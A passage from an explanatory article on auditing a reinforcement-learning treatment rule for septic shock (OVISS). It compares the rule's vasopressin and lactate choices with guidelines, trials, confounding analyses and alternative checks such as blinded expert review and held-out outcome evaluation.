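| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19 percent lower (confidence interval 9 to 27 percent).

Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote the reward function for OVISS themselves, as a weighted sum of survival, lactate, MAP, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure. An audit of that reward would therefore test their choices, not an inference about what doctors value. Those choices also favour vasopressin, which can earn reward even if it doesn't help the patient survive, because it raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. The results were no longer statistically significant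 when the researchers gave every part of the reward the same weight, or when they divided the records into two-hour periods instead of one-hour ones.

The conflict with the guideline is also less clear than the table suggests. Neither the 2016 nor the 2026 advice gives a dose at which to add vasopressin. The 2026 panel reports only that its members who use the drug add it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3, which it describes as similar to the OVISS rule. But 0.3 is slightly closer to the doctors' 0.37 than to the rule's 0.20. The main disagreement is over how many patients need the drug. A quarter of vasopressin starts under the rule came at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or less, when few doctors would call the dose escalating.

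One of the OVISS researchers, Derek Angus, also sits on the guideline panel. If a later edition adopts a lower threshold because of OVISS, its agreement with OVISS will not be independent evidence.

The lower death rate may come from confounding. The records did not show where each patient's infection was or how soon doctors dealt with its source. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it had a 1.46-fold association with both death and agreement with the rule, which is not a very strong association. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

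Other observational research is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes a study in which the odds of death were 31 percent lower when doctors started vasopressin within six hours. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another study and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any time limit.

Randomised trials give early vasopressin only partial support. Prescott and colleagues pooled two trials in which doctors started with vasopressin instead of norepinephrine. Deaths were no less common (relative risk 1.07, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.28), but the need for dialysis was 30 percent lower. OVISS also found less dialysis when doctors agreed with the rule, so that part of its result is more credible than the reduction in deaths. In nine trials of adding vasopressin to norepinephrine, the risk of death was 11 percent lower (confidence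 interval 21 percent lower to 1 percent higher). The largest of these, VASST, showed no clear benefit overall, although patients with milder shock seemed to do better. That agrees with OVISS, but differences between subgroups often arise by chance.

The auditor therefore puts q for "not yet" between 0.4 and 0.7. Doctors can't have copied an early start from guidelines that don't recommend one, so c is again zero. After accounting for the mismatch, confidence in the learned preference is between 0.39 and 0.86.

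That range is wide, but the mismatch is still more useful than the fluid match because it rules out copying and identifies a specific decision that researchers can test. VASSPR, a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, compares a lower with a higher threshold for adding vasopressin, according to the University of Aberdeen. Its planned completion date was July 2026, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* gives July 2027 as the deadline for reporting results. Find Trial's *Comparing early vasopressin to norepinephrine for treating septic shock* describes NoVa, a Brazilian trial designed to enrol 2,800 patients and compare early vasopressin with later use as a rescue drug.

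Fewer deaths with early vasopressin in these trials would favour the learned preference over waiting. If deaths were equal, the choice would depend on how doctors weigh avoiding dialysis against the drug's cost and a possible risk of damage to the fingers and toes. Neither trial would fully test the OVISS rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. To test it fully, investigators would have to show the rule's advice to a random half of doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other half.

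### Reporting the results

The auditor reports each element separately, with the ranges that produced the result.

| Element | Result | q | c | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Match | 0.90–0.97 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.69–0.94 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Early fluid | Match | 0.4–0.7 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.42–0.74 | 0.41–0.76 |
| Lactate | Mismatch | 0.7–0.9 | 0 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.14–0.63 |
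| Vasopressin | Mismatch | 0.4–0.7 | 0 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.39–0.86 |

A single score, such as "50 percent agreement", would give the two matches equal weight and hide the lactate problem. Someone who disagrees with the auditor about fluids can change that row without changing the others.

If the auditor instead wanted to know whether the software had recovered the doctors' aims, the fluid match would be some evidence that it had, because doctors had good reason to follow the 2016 advice, whether or not it was right. If the chance that they followed it was between 0.7 and 0.9, a method that is right 90 percent of the time would match the advice in 66 to 82 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a useless method. The match would therefore multiply the odds that the method is sound by 1.3 to 1.6.

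The 2016 edition doesn't give a norepinephrine dose at which to start vasopressin, so the auditor would have to look at what the hospital's doctors did. If they usually waited until norepinephrine reached 0.37, as the doctors in OVISS did, an inferred preference for starting at 0.2 could mean they wanted to act sooner but were slow. It could also mean the software misjudged how patients respond to the drug. Interviews could help distinguish these explanations.

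### Alternatives to a guideline check

The hospital could ask experts to choose between treatments for a set of patients, without telling them which choice the learned objective favours. Three clinicians who each spent five minutes on 100 cases would need only 25 hours in total. The experts could also judge cases that no recommendation covers and explain their reasons. Blinding stops them from deferring to the software but, as with the dental experts, doesn't remove shared errors. They may also disagree. Among the sepsis panelists who use vasopressin, the middle half add it at norepinephrine doses from 0.2 to 0.5. Reviewers like these could confirm that 0.2 is within the normal range of practice, but not that it is better than 0.4.

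Checking the objective against the outcomes of patients whose records the software has not seen takes even less work, because the data already exist. Kalimouttou and colleagues did this with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the rule would have. Few doctors follow such a rule closely. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule and the doctors both chose vasopressin at some point, only 14 percent received it in the hour the rule recommended. The estimates can therefore be very imprecise. Among the 628 Californian patients held back for testing, the rule's advantage was 15 points of reward, with a confidence interval from −48 to 129.

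How researchers prepare the records can also bias outcome checks. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined the common practice of dividing records into equal periods. In real records of insulin treatment, this often reversed the apparent order of cause and effect. When a high blood-sugar reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell within the same period, the reading appeared to come after the adjustment in more than 70 percent of cases.

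Frost and colleagues then trained software to give insulin to 30 simulated patients with diabetes. When they divided the records into two-hour or four-hour periods, an evaluation based on those records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the software achieved. With the original timings, the predictions were fairly accurate. The problem may be smaller in sepsis than in simulated diabetes, but four-hour periods are standard in sepsis research, and Tan and colleagues used them. Held-out outcomes are most useful for rejecting an objective that does badly even on favourable data.

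Randomised trials are a stronger check but take much longer. ARISE FLUIDS took four years and 51 hospitals to enrol 1,000 patients, and it addressed only one of the four elements in this audit. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 medical reinforcement-learning projects and found that only three had tested their software in a prospective trial with human patients.

Some trial designs take less work to run. In VASSPR, whole hospitals switch between the two thresholds, so staff don't have to assign each patient separately. Find Trial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic trial that uses alerts in the hospital's electronic records to compare early with standard timing. A hospital that already plans to show doctors an AI system's advice could use the same approach to test the disputed elements, starting with those where the guideline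 check left the widest range.
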